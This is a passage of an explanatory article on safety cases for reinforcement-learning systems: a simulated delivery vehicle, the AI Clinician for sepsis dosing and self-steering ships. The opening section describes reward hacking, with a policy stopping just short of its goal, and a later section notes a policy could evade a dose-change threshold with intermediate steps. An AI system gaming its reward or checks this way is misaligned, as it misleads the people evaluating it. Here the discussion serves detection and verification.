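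Stopping just short of the goal would be reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that its developers don't want. Developers can't detect this from the total reward, which is almost as high as for a successful mission. In AMLAS-RL, they use the reward mainly to see whether training is working, and they judge the finished policy on arrivals, collisions and time in unsafe zones. The reward helps explain why they expected safe behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the policy behaves safely.

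Engineers look for reward hacking at three stages of the method:

- **Model learning.** The developers log the reward function along with their other design choices. If a policy exploits the reward, they may discover that the safety requirements were too vague to guide its design.
- **Verification.** The verification team designs scenarios that could expose reward hacking, and measures safety directly.
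- **Deployment.** Engineers record the sequence of states and actions around each failure, and watch for odd habits such as always driving in reverse.

In the developers' own test, the vehicle reached the goal on 60.2% of missions and hit the obstacle on 7.56%, so it must have run out of energy on about 32%. This is a possible warning sign, because successful missions ended with 161 units left on average, which means they took about 89 steps. A vehicle that hasn't arrived after 250 steps may be stuck rather than slow, although some successful missions could have taken much longer than average. It might be circling, unable to find a way round an unsafe zone, or waiting just short of the goal. Imrie and colleagues don't analyse these missions, but watching a few dozen of them would probably show what happened.

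### Does the vehicle succeed on 60% of missions?

The developers trained the vehicle for 500 runs and then tested it on 1,000 random missions. The verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, ran another 500 random missions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also ran the 5,000 missions on which it based its PRISM model.

Imrie and colleagues say that the test and model-checking results agree that the vehicle complies with its requirements, except when it starts near the obstacle. They compare each result with its limit but don't give a margin of error. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent missions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

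$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This gives the intervals in brackets, treating the model-checking result as a rate over 5,000 missions:

| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Hit the obstacle | Average steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% (57.2–63.2%) | 7.56% (5.9–9.2%) | 15.94 |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% (56.5–65.1%) | 5.4% (3.4–7.4%) | 15.51 |
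| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% (51.5–63.7%) | 7.6% (4.3–10.9%) | 23.48 |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% (59.0–61.8%) | 5.8% (5.2–6.4%) | 17.52 |

Every interval for the success rate includes values below 60%, so none of the tests establishes SR1. Even pooling all 6,500 random missions gives an interval of 59.2% to 61.6%.

The vehicle may well meet the requirement, but a vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score at least 60% in about 27% of 1,000-mission tests. AMLAS-RL allows developers to train several candidates and pick the best. If they trained five that each had a true rate of 59%, there would be a 79% chance that at least one passed. The separate verification team provides some protection, because a candidate that passed by luck has to pass again on new missions.

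More testing could show whether the success rate is above 60%, but it would take far fewer missions with a better policy. If the vehicle kept succeeding on 60.4% of missions, the verifiers would need about 57,000 missions before the whole interval was above 60%. With a success rate of 65%, they would need about 350.

Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), at the University of York, had already addressed this problem with *FACT*, a model checker that reports a confidence interval instead of a single probability. It derives a formula for the result in terms of the unknown transition probabilities, then finds the highest and lowest values the formula can take when each probability stays within its own confidence interval. Suppose a vehicle gets near an obstacle 100 times and collides 5 times. The true collision probability from there could be anything from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the other probabilities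 in the previous section's simplified four-state model are treated as known, the overall collision probability would then be between 0.4% and 2.7%, rather than 1.2%.

In many of the scenarios that Calinescu and colleagues studied, models built from single estimates "misleadingly suggested that requirements were met". Imrie and colleagues' model-checking result for SR1 may be misleading in the same way.

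The evidence for SR3 is better. In all three tests with random starts, the interval for the collision rate is entirely below 10%. Near the obstacle, the observed rate of 7.6% is also below 10%, but the interval extends to 10.9%, so the 250 missions don't show that the vehicle meets SR3 there.

A reviewer should also ask how the 7.56% was calculated. It can't be a share of 1,000 missions, since 75 collisions would be 7.5% and 76 would be 7.6%. Perhaps the developers averaged several tests or left out some missions. Either would change the interval, so a safety case should give the number of collisions and missions as well as the percentage.

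### An average says little about each mission

SR2 limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the evidence for it is an average over many missions. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be 16, almost the same as the 15.94 reported from the developers' test, yet one mission in five would have spent three times the limit. From the reported average alone, we can conclude only that at most 76% of missions broke the limit.

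An average above the limit is more informative. When the vehicle started near the obstacle, the average was 23.48 steps, so some missions must have exceeded the 20-step limit. Since no mission lasts longer than 250 steps, at least 4 of the 250 missions exceeded the limit, and probably many more.

The developers and verifiers could have counted how many missions spent more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. They would also have had to change the requirement because, by the rule of three, even 500 missions without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. A testable version of SR2 would allow, say, 1% of missions to exceed the 20-step limit.

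The model has a similar limitation. Its abstract state records whether the vehicle is in an unsafe zone but not how long it has spent in one, so PRISM can calculate the average time but not the probability of exceeding 20 steps. The verifiers could fix this by adding a counter that stops at 21.

The tests also don't measure what happens after the vehicle runs out of energy, because the mission and the count of steps end at that point. A real vehicle that ran out of energy in an unsafe zone would stay there, with its cargo, until somebody came to get it.

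### Errors in the formulas

In the verification plan, each formula should restate a safety requirement precisely. The swapped codes for collision and arrival are one of several places where the paper doesn't match what Imrie and colleagues evidently intended:

| As printed | Taken literally |
|---|---|
| The code for a collision is 2 and the code for arrival is 3, but the formulas use them the other way round. | The vehicle must collide on at least 60% of missions and arrive on at most 10%. |
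| The reward subtracts a cost of −10 for a collision. | Each collision earns the vehicle 10 points. |
| Arrival means being at a distance of exactly zero from the goal. | The vehicle almost never arrives. |
| Time in unsafe zones adds up until the vehicle arrives. | The expected time is infinite. |

The last row follows from a rule in PRISM's documentation that the expected total up to some event is infinite unless the event is certain to happen. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* gives the same rule for formulas that use "until", as this one does. The vehicle arrives on only about 60% of missions, so the printed formula can't have produced the reported 17.52 steps. That figure might instead be an average over all missions or over only the successful ones. An average over only the successful ones would leave out any vehicle that got stuck in an unsafe zone.

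The formulas for SR1 and SR3 also lack an operator for "eventually", which PRISM's *The P operator* writes as F. Without it, they don't specify when the vehicle has to be at the goal.

Most of these are probably errors in the paper, not the code. If the verifiers had swapped the two codes, PRISM would have reported that the vehicle failed both SR1 and SR3. The sign error in the reward would have been even more obvious. Safety-Gymnasium's standard level places objects in a square 3 metres wide, so with $\beta$ equal to 1, a vehicle could earn at most about 4.2 points by driving from corner to corner. If a crash had earned 10 points, the vehicle would surely have learned to crash on more than 5–8% of missions.

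But a reviewer can't approve a safety case by assuming that the code is more accurate than the document. The reviewer needs to see the formulas exactly as the verifiers ran them, and the verifiers need to test those formulas. For example, the verifiers could write three short missions in which the vehicle arrives, crashes or runs out of energy, and check that each formula classifies them correctly, which would immediately reveal the swapped codes. This check is still needed when there is a separate verification team, because that team writes the formulas.

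Language models might help review safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes prompts that apply formal review rules to safety cases written in GSN, to detect possible problems and suggest solutions. In the delivery-vehicle example, a tool that read only the GSN diagram would miss the errors, because they are in the evidence that the argument would cite.

### What the targeted tests achieved

The 250 missions that started near the obstacle are the most useful part of the example. In a square 3 metres wide, only about 1.7% of random starting positions are between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The general verification therefore included about nine such missions, too few to reveal a weakness. The verification team found the weakness by separately testing a situation that looked dangerous.

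Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle can't satisfy SR1 or SR2 in this situation. They are right about SR2, given the average of 23.48 steps. The evidence that the vehicle fails SR1 is weaker, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would score 57.6% or less in about a quarter of such tests. SR1 also doesn't specify whether the vehicle must succeed on 60% of missions overall or from every kind of starting position. Imrie and colleagues apply it to the positions near the obstacle, which is the more cautious reading. SR1 should state which reading is meant, so that nobody can choose the easier one after seeing the results.

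The advice to return to the third stage makes sense because training also used random starting positions. Only about nine of the 500 training runs would have started this close to the obstacle, and the developers could add more such runs. They might also need to change the reward in the fourth stage. Under the original AMLAS guidance from Hawkins and colleagues, a failed verification may also lead engineers to reconsider the requirements. That is reasonable if a requirement was wrong, but a reviewer should be suspicious if the required success rate drops from 60% to 57% just after a vehicle scores 57.6%.

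Imrie and colleagues recognise that the verification team will also need a new plan. Once the developers know that the vehicle failed near the obstacle, they can train for that test, so passing it would be weaker evidence that the vehicle can handle other difficult situations. The paper doesn't include a second round, so it doesn't show whether the developers could fix the weakness without creating another.

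Even so, the failure came early enough to be useful. In AMLAS-RL, engineers set the requirements and plan the tests before they train the policy, so a failed test can still change how they train it. Imrie and colleagues contrast this approach with a safety case for a small-scale car, built by applying three stages of AMLAS to an existing component.

### What the simulation leaves out

The vehicle has almost no perception problem to solve. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, each simulated range sensor detects one type of object and ignores the others, so the vehicle never mistakes the obstacle for the goal, and the obstacle never hides the goal from view. A real range sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and other software must identify the object. Errors in that software would affect the policy's inputs, and the 6,750 simulated missions provide no evidence about how the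 policy would respond to them.

Nothing else in the environment moves by itself, either. A vehicle in a warehouse would meet people who step aside, stop suddenly or try to get past. Imrie and colleagues plan to use a physical robot next, such as the wheeled Husky, which would give them their first evidence about wheel slip, sensor noise and delays.

Several of the same researchers have also worked on a harder problem. The University of York describes a project on how reinforcement learning could safely control a robotic arm inside a contaminated glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. A delivery vehicle can attempt thousands of missions in a simulator, and a physical one could attempt perhaps hundreds in an empty room. An arm among radioactive waste could practise much less, so most of the evidence about its success rate would have to come from simulation or a clean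 replica of the glovebox.

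## What does the sepsis treatment case show?

The AI Clinician learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), because it could not practise in a simulator as a delivery vehicle can. In separate papers, researchers have studied its hazards, its estimated benefit and how doctors react to this kind of advice, but they have not combined this work into a complete safety case.

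### How the AI Clinician chooses doses

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They took up to 72 hours of each record, split it into 4-hour blocks, and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. An algorithm then sorted the blocks by similarity into 750 groups, which are the policy's states.

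Each action combines the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor given in a block. Fluid and vasopressor each have five levels, including none, so there are 25 actions. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated which action had the highest expected reward in each state.

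The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 state-action pairs, more than the number of admissions. Each patient supplies about 14 blocks, and 80% of the admissions went into training, so the policy learned from roughly 197,000 decisions, an average of 10 or 11 per pair. The decisions are spread very unevenly, because doctors rarely use most of the 25 actions in any one state. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the suggested action more than 5% of the time.

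A dose given in 5% of a state's training decisions can still look safe by chance. An average state has about 260 training decisions, so 5% is only 13. If a fifth of patients die whatever dose they get, there is about a 5% chance that all 13 survive and the dose looks perfect. Because the policy takes the highest-scoring dose in each state, it tends to pick doses that scored well by chance.

This problem affects the sickest patients most. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a concern that common treatments score badly in these patients because many of them die, while rare treatments have high but noisy scores. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues saw this in policies they trained on similar records. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, most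 of whom had received aggressive treatment.

The policy also depends on how patient records are grouped into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their records into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement was 14%. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different groupings and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value. A safety case would still need a reason why a patient's dose should depend on the random starting point of the sorting.

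### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

The University of York reports that its researcher Yan Jia applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician and identified its lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous doses as a potential hazard. Festor and colleagues then defined four unsafe scenarios, which covered too little or too much of each drug. Expert clinicians refined the scenarios over several rounds, using the medical literature and the variables available in the records.

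| | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL per hour) | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

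Blood pressure here means the average pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Doctors don't agree on exact cut-offs for low and high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians in all four scenarios, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. Scenario C had only 661 decisions, so the policy's rate needed to be about 5 percentage points below the clinicians' rate to reach significance. In scenario A, a difference of less than 1 point would have been enough. Both figures are too low because the significance test treats successive decisions about the same patient as independent.

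To make the policy safer, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios. They found the figure by trial and error, and then retrained the policy:

| | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Change from clinicians | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | −6.6% | 99.5 |
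| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | −11.9% | 90 |

The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the paper. A misprint seems more likely than some decisions belonging to two scenarios. The number of decisions is more than three times what 17,083 admissions could produce in 4-hour blocks, so these figures come from a different dataset than the 18,750 pairs.

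Festor and colleagues conclude that they improved safety without a substantial loss of performance, but the improvement was small. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or 6%, even though the scenarios were meant to describe "obviously" dangerous decisions.

The size of the penalty may explain why so many unsafe recommendations remained. If survival and death were still scored at 100 and −100 points, a 30-point penalty would offset a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. The policy would still recommend an unsafe dose if it estimated a larger increase, and errors of 15 percentage points are common in estimates based on 13 patients. A rule that blocked the four kinds of unsafe dose would have prevented all of these recommendations.

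The comparison with doctors also assumes that their "unsafe" decisions were mistakes. In scenario A, these decisions were associated with less severe organ failure, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. In scenario B, some patients with bleeding around the brain may have needed unusually high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge such cases, and add that the data probably include some dying patients whose doctors left low blood pressure untreated. A policy can therefore score better than doctors partly because the doctors knew something that isn't in the records.

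These counts come from an open-loop test, so they don't measure how often the policy would make unsafe recommendations for patients who had been treated according to its advice for two days.

### A hazard that lies between two doses

Each of those four scenarios concerns a single decision. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues had already studied a hazard that is visible only when comparing two decisions. A sudden drop in the vasopressor dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can cause very high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes.

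A team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant found the hazard with a variant of HAZOP. They traced it to 19 possible causes, from a kinked drip line to a poorly chosen cost function in training. Then they tested an existing deep RL policy, not the AI Clinician, on the records of 2,160 patients. They counted the patients whose dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next:

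| | Patients with a large change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 170 (8%) |

Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous dose to the policy's state, because a policy can't avoid abrupt dose changes without information about the previous dose. They also added a penalty to the cost function for dose changes above 0.75. Together, these modifications cut the number of patients with a large dose change by 77.5%.

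The requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and Jia and colleagues think the modified policy meets it. But the policy's rate of sudden changes, 8%, is still nearly three times the clinicians', a difference far larger than chance would explain. Because the requirement doesn't specify how close the rate must be, a reviewer can't say whether the policy meets it.

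The threshold also has a loophole. The policy chooses among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 counts as a large change, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746 and does not. A policy could therefore learn to stay under the threshold by giving a small dose before the largest one. Verifiers could detect this by reporting the whole distribution of dose changes instead of the share above one threshold.

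Jia and colleagues also drew a safety case in GSN, whose top claim is that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment "is controlled". They developed the branch for sudden changes in vasopressors, using the policy's design, data and test results, and protections such as the infusion pump's alarm and the doctor's final decision. They left the branches for fluids and the other five vasopressor hazards undeveloped. The diagram is a useful example of how such a case would fit together, but its evidence covers only one hazard.

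The two studies complement each other because a policy could avoid all four of Festor and colleagues' scenarios and still swing between no vasopressor and a high dose. The requirements can conflict, since a patient whose blood pressure suddenly collapses may need a large increase in dose. Engineers would have to decide which requirement takes priority before setting the two penalties.

### Estimating survival from other people's decisions

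Avoiding dangerous doses doesn't show that patients would do well under the policy. For that, researchers applied off-policy evaluation to the doctors' records. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\mu$ describes the doctors' choices, the weight of a patient with $T$ decisions is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

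The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes $R_i$:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that Komorowski and colleagues used this version, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates less variable.

In an invented example, 100 patients in the same condition each receive two doses, each either high or low. Doctors choose the low dose 20% of the time, and the new policy would choose it 90% of the time. Each low dose therefore multiplies a patient's statistical weight by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each high dose multiplies it by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

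| Doses received | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 64 | 48 | 0.016 | 1 |
| One of each | 32 | 26 | 0.56 | 18 |
| Both low | 4 | 4 | 20.25 | 81 |

Under the doctors' treatment, 78% of the patients survived. The new policy's estimated survival rate is 96%, but if just one of the four patients in the last row had died, the estimate would be 76%, slightly worse than the doctors' rate.

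The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would give about as much information:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is about 6, although there are 100 patients. It shrinks quickly as the number of decisions per patient grows. With five decisions instead of two, researchers would need about 110,000 patients for an effective sample size of 100.

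Few patients in the AI Clinician's data are likely to have received the policy's preferred treatment at all of their 14 or so decision points. For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. Patients whose treatment differed from the policy's preference could then still count, but usually with very little weight.

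The loss of effective sample size can be severe with real data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an evaluation of drug treatment after stroke in which 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, compared with a recommended minimum of 10% cited in the paper. The largest weight was about 980 trillion.

The AI Clinician's results suggest a similar problem. Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, and estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the policy. Their discount factor of 0.99 per block makes survival worth about 86 points after a typical stay. The doctors' 56.9 therefore corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, and the policy's 84.5 to a death rate of about 1%.

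No change in fluids and vasopressors is likely to save almost everybody with sepsis, so a more plausible explanation is that nearly all the weight fell on patients who survived. When the researchers resampled the data 2,000 times, the lower quartile of the policy's value was 84.3, exactly the score of a single patient who survives after the full 18 blocks.

Festor and colleagues' later estimates are just as hard to believe if they are read as survival rates. On a scale from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died, and the clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half of their patients died, when about a fifth actually did. Unless the scale had changed, the drop from 99.5 to 90 after retraining is poor evidence of how many more patients would die because of the penalty.

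### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, saw a warning sign in the original results, where a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's estimate discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

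Their explanation of the zero-drug score is convincing, but it confirms that the method can rank a bad policy above the doctors because of which patients it counts. The AI Clinician recommends different doses, so its score is based on a different selection of patients, which could also be favourable.

Jeter and colleagues also argue that a policy can avoid being graded on difficult cases by acting differently from the doctors in those cases. Komorowski and colleagues agree that little can be inferred when the policy and the doctors disagree, but say this is true whichever was right, and they see no sign that the evaluation method favours the AI. Even if they are correct, a safety case needs evidence about the cases where the policy departs from normal practice, and this method provides the least evidence there.

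Critics also object to the 4-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure may plummet, a doctor may give a vasopressor, and the pressure may recover. The record could then show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and the policy might learn to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as an initial compromise with the available data.

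The critics' own experiment is weaker. Jeter and colleagues trained a similar policy and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. But they used 1-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues fairly object that one patient's record from a different model is little evidence about their own.

To defend their model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. Like the delivery vehicle's PRISM model, it was built from recorded frequencies, so it should reproduce the overall rate in those records almost automatically. The close match therefore doesn't show that the model can predict what happens under different treatment.

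Komorowski and colleagues also found that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's suggestions had the lowest death rate. This could be because the suggestions were good, or because patients who were easy to treat received typical doses. The measure was also crude. As they acknowledge, a patient who received a litre more fluid than suggested and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

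Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, had tested the evaluation methods. They split the records at random 50 times, trained a policy on each split and estimated its value in several ways. Estimates from the unweighted methods varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. One weighted method suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors, but it relied partly on an optimistic model of patients. The apparent advantage disappeared with a weighted method that used no model. Policies trained by newer methods are also hard to evaluate, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) concludes that reliable benchmarks "remain elusive".

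### Do doctors stop unsafe advice?

The AI Clinician's developers intend it to advise doctors, who could reject a dangerous dose. In *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, and for each one prescribed both drugs, saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. The doctors also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

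The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the experiment tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician. Each doctor saw six recommendations, two of which were unsafe because they involved extreme underdosing or overdosing. The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe ones, so about six went through.

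In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind after they had made a decision. Two junior doctors switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Unsafe advice could also influence the doctors' own prescriptions. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

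Explanations didn't seem to help the doctors catch errors. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't spend significantly more time on its explanations or go back to the patient's charts. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an earlier computer-based experiment. In it, 86 doctors prescribed for 16 patients each, with no help, other doctors' doses, an AI's suggestion, or a suggestion with an explanation. The AI's suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL per hour without an explanation and 85 mL per hour with one. Doctors' own reports of how useful the explanations were didn't predict whether they followed the advice.

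The 83% probably overstates how many unsafe recommendations doctors would catch in a hospital. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, compared with about 2% of the retrained AI Clinician's, and people may pay less attention after many sensible suggestions. The researchers also designed the unsafe advice so that most clinicians would consider it inappropriate. In scenario A of the safety study, doctors had made the "unsafe" decision themselves 54% of the time, so many would presumably accept a recommendation to do the same.

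Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A policy can only improve on doctors' decisions by recommending something they would not have done. If doctors reject the advice whenever it surprises them, they remove much of the possible benefit along with the danger.

### What researchers have tested on patients

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues referred to an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, one that collects new data as patients receive care. Such evidence was still scarce in 2026. The May 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes RL as promising for individual fluid treatment, but calls most of the data on such methods "retrospective and hypothesis-generating". *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation.

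Systems that detect sepsis have got further than dosing policies. The May 2026 review describes a study in which five emergency departments introduced automated monitoring along with specialist nurses and remote consultations. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. A detector is easier to test than a dosing policy because staff can later check whether the patient had sepsis, while nobody can check what would have happened after a different dose.

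The review also describes ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a trial in which doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and started vasopressors early in some others. Patients treated this way needed organ support for less time, despite receiving less fluid. The doctors followed written rules, so a learned policy would have to improve on those rules, not just on the varied practice in old records.

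Jia and colleagues suggest starting with a "silent mode", in which the system makes recommendations that nobody uses. This would reveal missing data, delays and dangerous doses without putting patients at risk, but it is another open-loop test. To measure the system's effect on survival, a trial would have to show the recommendations to some patients' doctors and not to others'. It would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level.

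### Which claims does the evidence support?

The claim about requirements has the best support. Both safety studies trace specific dosing rules to specific injuries, and a clinician can dispute any threshold. But the lists are far from complete. Festor and colleagues name other hazards, such as rapidly giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure. Neither study sets a tolerable rate of unsafe recommendations, and "fewer than doctors" is a weak standard where doctors made the unsafe decision more than half the time.

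The claim that the data are sufficient has much less support. Festor and colleagues left AMLAS's data stage out of their study and referred readers to the 2018 paper for it. The training records come from one hospital and end in 2012, and they contain few examples of many of the doses the policy might recommend. Tests at 128 other hospitals help show whether the patients were typical, but they can't show the outcomes of treatments that doctors there rarely gave.

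Verification succeeds only for the narrower requirements. Verifiers can count exactly how often a policy breaks a dosing rule in recorded situations, and both teams used such counts to find and reduce unsafe behaviour. The counts would support a claim that the retrained AI Clinician recommends the four kinds of dose slightly less often than doctors gave them to similar patients. The counts don't cover situations that the policy's own doses would create. The off-policy estimates are too unreliable to support a claim that more patients would survive.

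## What has been argued for ships that steer themselves?

Doctors have no agreed rule for the best dose of fluid, but ships have detailed written rules for avoiding each other. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) in 1972. Engineers who train a policy to steer a ship therefore start with requirements that the law has already set. For two ships with engines that are on course to collide in open water, there are three kinds of encounter:

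- **Head-on:** both ships turn right.
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its right gives way. The other ship "stands on", meaning that it keeps its course and speed.
- **Overtaking:** the ship that is overtaking keeps clear, and the other stands on.

### What good seamanship involves

Suppose two ships, each doing 5 metres per second (about 10 knots), approach at right angles and will collide in seven minutes if neither turns. A learned policy steers one of them. The other ship has that one on its right, so the other ship must give way and the policy must hold its course and speed.

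Under the COLREGs, if another ship is required to give way, a ship steered by a learned policy may act once it is apparent that the other isn't taking appropriate action. It must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rules give no time or distance for either point. They also require any avoiding action to show "good seamanship", which they don't define.

An experienced officer would consider what kind of ship the other is. A small fishing boat can turn away in seconds, so five minutes is plenty. A loaded tanker that hasn't begun to turn by then may not have noticed the danger. Acting early is also risky. If the policy's ship slows to let the other pass ahead just as the other makes its overdue turn to pass behind, they may still collide. The officer might call the other ship by radio first, or notice a sandbank that explains why it is holding its course. Nobody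 can list all such considerations in advance, so any formula for good seamanship has to leave most of them out.

### Turning the rules into formulas

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, replace these judgements with numbers. They write the rules in temporal logic. With their settings in seconds, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing encounter is roughly

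$$\mathbf{G}\big(c \rightarrow (\mathbf{F}_{[0,130]}\,m \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[60,200]}\,\neg d)\big)$$

- $c$ is true when a new crossing encounter begins and looks set to last at least a minute.
- $m$ is true once the ship has turned at least 20 degrees to the right.
- $d$ is true if the ships would collide within the next 420 seconds on their present courses and speeds.
- $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".

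The ship must therefore make its turn within 130 seconds and be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins.

An emergency rule overrides the others. At each step, a program works out everywhere the other ship could be during the next three minutes if it accelerated in any direction at up to 0.045 metres per second squared. If any of those positions overlaps where the policy's ship will be at that moment, the situation counts as an emergency.

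In the crossing above, this condition becomes true between four and a half and five minutes before the collision, so under the formula the stand-on ship should act then. Apart from a small allowance for hull size, the timing is the same for a fishing boat and a tanker.

The settings also affect each other. If the other ship followed the same crossing rule, it would have until 290 seconds before the collision to complete its turn, which is about when the emergency begins. A small change to any setting could determine whether a late but lawful turn triggers an emergency manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff say that somebody has to tune the settings by hand so that a ship can satisfy all the rules. They leave it to future work to prove that their own settings achieve this.

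### Letting the policy choose only verified actions

Krasowski and Althoff trained the policy by RL in a simulator. A conventional program keeps track of which rule applies and limits the policy's options:

- **No rule applies.** The policy can choose any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates.
- **The ship must give way.** The program searches for manoeuvres that begin with a large enough turn in the right direction. It extends them in 40-second segments, up to 200 seconds, and keeps those that clear the other ship with a safety margin. The policy chooses among the ones that remain.
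- **The ship must stand on.** The only option is to keep the same course and speed.
- **There is an emergency.** A conventional controller takes over. Depending on where the other ship is, it steers behind the other's stern, turns 90 degrees or accelerates away.

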